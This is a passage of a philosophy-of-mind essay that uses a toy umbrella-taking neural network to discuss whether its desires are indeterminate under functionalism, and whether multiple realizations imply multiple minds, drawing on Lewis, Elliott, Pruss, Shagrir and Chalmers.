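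For most purposes, treating reference as indeterminate seems the best of these options. We can then keep whatever the remaining assignments have in common, without choosing arbitrarily between them or adding together the desires they attribute to the network.

### Where a desire is and what it is for

Elliott distinguishes two kinds of tie in *Of Mice and Madmen*. Occupant indeterminacy arises when different physical states fit the role of the same mental state. Role indeterminacy arises when different mental states have indistinguishable roles, so we could identify the same physical state with either.

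We can construct an example of occupant indeterminacy by restoring the clause about the reward setting and adding a relay unit, k, to the umbrella network. The relay copies h₂, and the output unit now adds h₁ and k. The reward setting causes both h₂ and k to be 1, and each combines with the belief to cause the network to take an umbrella, so both fit the role of the desire to stay dry. They occur in the same situations, so the two assignments always agree about whether the network wants to stay dry, but the role doesn't determine which state is that desire.

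Which candidate is the desire could still matter to someone who edits the network. Suppose they force k to 0 while h₂ stays at 1. The network will leave its umbrella at home even if there are clouds. If the desire to stay dry is h₂ being at 1, the network still has that desire but no longer acts on it. If the desire is k being at 1, the edit has removed it.

Lewis's 1997 rule doesn't clearly settle this case, because he doesn't say how to measure whether two realizations are similar enough. The two units are separate parts of the network, so if we compare them physically, they might be too different, in which case the network would have no desire to stay dry. But the two assignments ascribe exactly the same desires whenever the network runs normally. Comparing the desires they ascribe seems better, since adding a relay shouldn't stop a network from wanting something.

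The 60% and 30% assignments are an example of a tie about what a network wants. The 60% assignment gives the highest utility to leaving the umbrella at home on a dry day, while the 30% assignment gives it to having the umbrella in the rain. If the network could choose the weather and then decide whether to take an umbrella, it would therefore choose dry weather according to the 60% assignment and rain according to the 30% assignment.

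Suppose the network has no influence over the weather and our theory rules out neither assignment. We might know exactly which units and connections the network uses to make its decision, and both assignments might involve the same ones. But "The network would rather have dry weather" is true on one assignment and false on the other, so what the network wants is indeterminate.

The desire itself is indeterminate only in this second example, because a desire is partly defined by what it is for. Moving the desire to stay dry from h₂ to k doesn't change what it is for, but changing the utilities can change which outcome the network wants most, even if all the physical states stay the same.

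Some facts about the network's desires are determinate in the second example. On both assignments, the network prefers to have the umbrella if it rains and to leave it at home if it stays dry. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says that when a simple description of someone's mind is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, some subtler description will definitely apply. Here, the subtler description could give the products of the probabilities and utilities, which are the same on both assignments.

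Occupant indeterminacy isn't always as harmless as in the relay example. Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each. Every neuron is of type a or type b, and the mice have from zero to five b neurons. Those with mostly a neurons behave in an a-like way, and the others behave in a b-like way. According to mouse psychology, mental state Mₐ typically causes a-like behaviour and M_b typically causes b-like behaviour, where "typically" allows one exception. We could identify Mₐ with having mostly a neurons. But we could also move one a-like mouse into the M_b group and one b-like mouse into the Mₐ group, since each group would then have only one exception. We could swap any such pair, so it is indeterminate which mental state each mouse is in.

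Elliott argues that the same thing happens to people on Lewis's theory, because Lewis defines mental states by what is typical of a large population. A definition that tolerates exceptions might cause a similar problem within one network. If the state identified as a desire is present on a million inputs, adding or removing one input hardly changes the state's typical causes and effects, but it changes whether the network has the desire on that input. One could prefer assignments with fewer exceptions or with more natural occupants, but Elliott thinks the first remedy would create more problems than it solves and the second has difficulties too.

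He thinks functionalists can accept that some strange non-human creatures might have radically indeterminate mental states. It would be much worse if their theory implied this about most people. A network with no determinate desires is therefore not by itself a counterexample to functionalism.

### Do several realizations mean several minds?

If two sets of states each fit the whole theory, we might conclude that the network has two minds, each with its own beliefs and desires. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism multiplies minds in an absurd way. He imagines a thinking system, A, whose parts all work deterministically, and a duplicate, A*, too far away for either to affect the other. There should be two minds. But we can treat each part of A and its duplicate as a single part of a larger system, A**. Such a pair is in a given state when both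 members are, and it counts as broken if they differ. Since A and A* stay in step, A** goes through the same sequence of states as A. If everything with the functional organization of a mind is a mind, A** is a third mind.

Pruss answers the objection that one mind can't contain another by imagining that we replace a tiny part of someone's brain with a miniature person who does the same job. A functionalist would have to say that both people can think. Another objection is that A** isn't a single system, since its two halves aren't connected. Pruss therefore connects the inputs of A to those of A*, and likewise their outputs. He thinks this wouldn't create a third mind, just as making two people's muscles move in unison wouldn't create a third person.

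Counting the whole arrangement as one mind doesn't work either. A and A* might diverge tomorrow, and there would then be two minds. Each would be the same mind as one of today's systems, so there must be two minds today.

Pruss admits that his argument doesn't yet cover systems that work partly by chance. If one part of A acts on the toss of a fair coin, it will match its duplicate only half the time, so A** won't behave like A. But to escape the argument this way, a functionalist would have to claim that every material mind contains some randomness. That reply wouldn't work for a deterministic neural network, because two copies running on the same inputs would go through the same states.

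A better reply might be to exclude A** because each of its states is just an agreement between two smaller systems that already fit the theory. The miniature person is different, because his thoughts differ from those of the person whose brain he is in. But another of Pruss's examples makes this condition hard to apply. He starts with one electronic mind, doubles every chip and wire, and then cuts the links between the two sets one at a time. There is one mind before the cutting, and there seem to be two afterwards. He sees no non-arbitrary point at which the original mind stops existing. Lewis's uniqueness clause doesn't help, because it applies to one individual at a time and so assumes we have already counted the individuals.

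Shagrir describes systems in which the same physical parts provide two realizations. One of his circuits computes "and" or "or", depending on which voltages count as a 1. Another computes "and" either way. A chain of four circuits that alternates between these two types computes four "ands" on one reading of the voltages, and "and", "or", "and", "or" on the other. A chain made only of circuits that always compute "and" runs the same program on both readings, but can be in a different state on each. For example, if every input and output is at 3 volts, they are all 0s if a 1 has to be above 5 volts, and all 1s if it only has to be above 2.5. Shagrir argues that if running the right program is enough for a mind, such a system could have two minds, one experiencing a red ball and the other a blue one.

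Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, and gives the example of a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir finds this less acceptable in his own cases, where he thinks the additional minds would be deluded and have no effects. One could stipulate that only the most complex program a system implements can give it a mind. But Shagrir points out that someone could then lose her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

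Gualtiero Piccinini suggests deciding what a system computes partly by how it interacts with its surroundings. Shagrir replies that this gives up the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Lewis can accept that consequence, since his definitions always included causal connections to stimuli and behaviour.

We have good reason to count two programs on one computer separately, because they can have separate inputs and outputs, and one can continue after the other stops. We have no such reason in the case of the relay network, because h₂ and k affect the same decision and the two assignments ascribe the same beliefs and desires. If reference is indeterminate, it is still true that the network has exactly one desire to stay dry, because it has exactly one under each assignment.

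The 60% and 30% assignments give us even less reason to count two minds. The two minds would share every physical state, input and action, and nothing in the network would distinguish them from one mind described in two ways.
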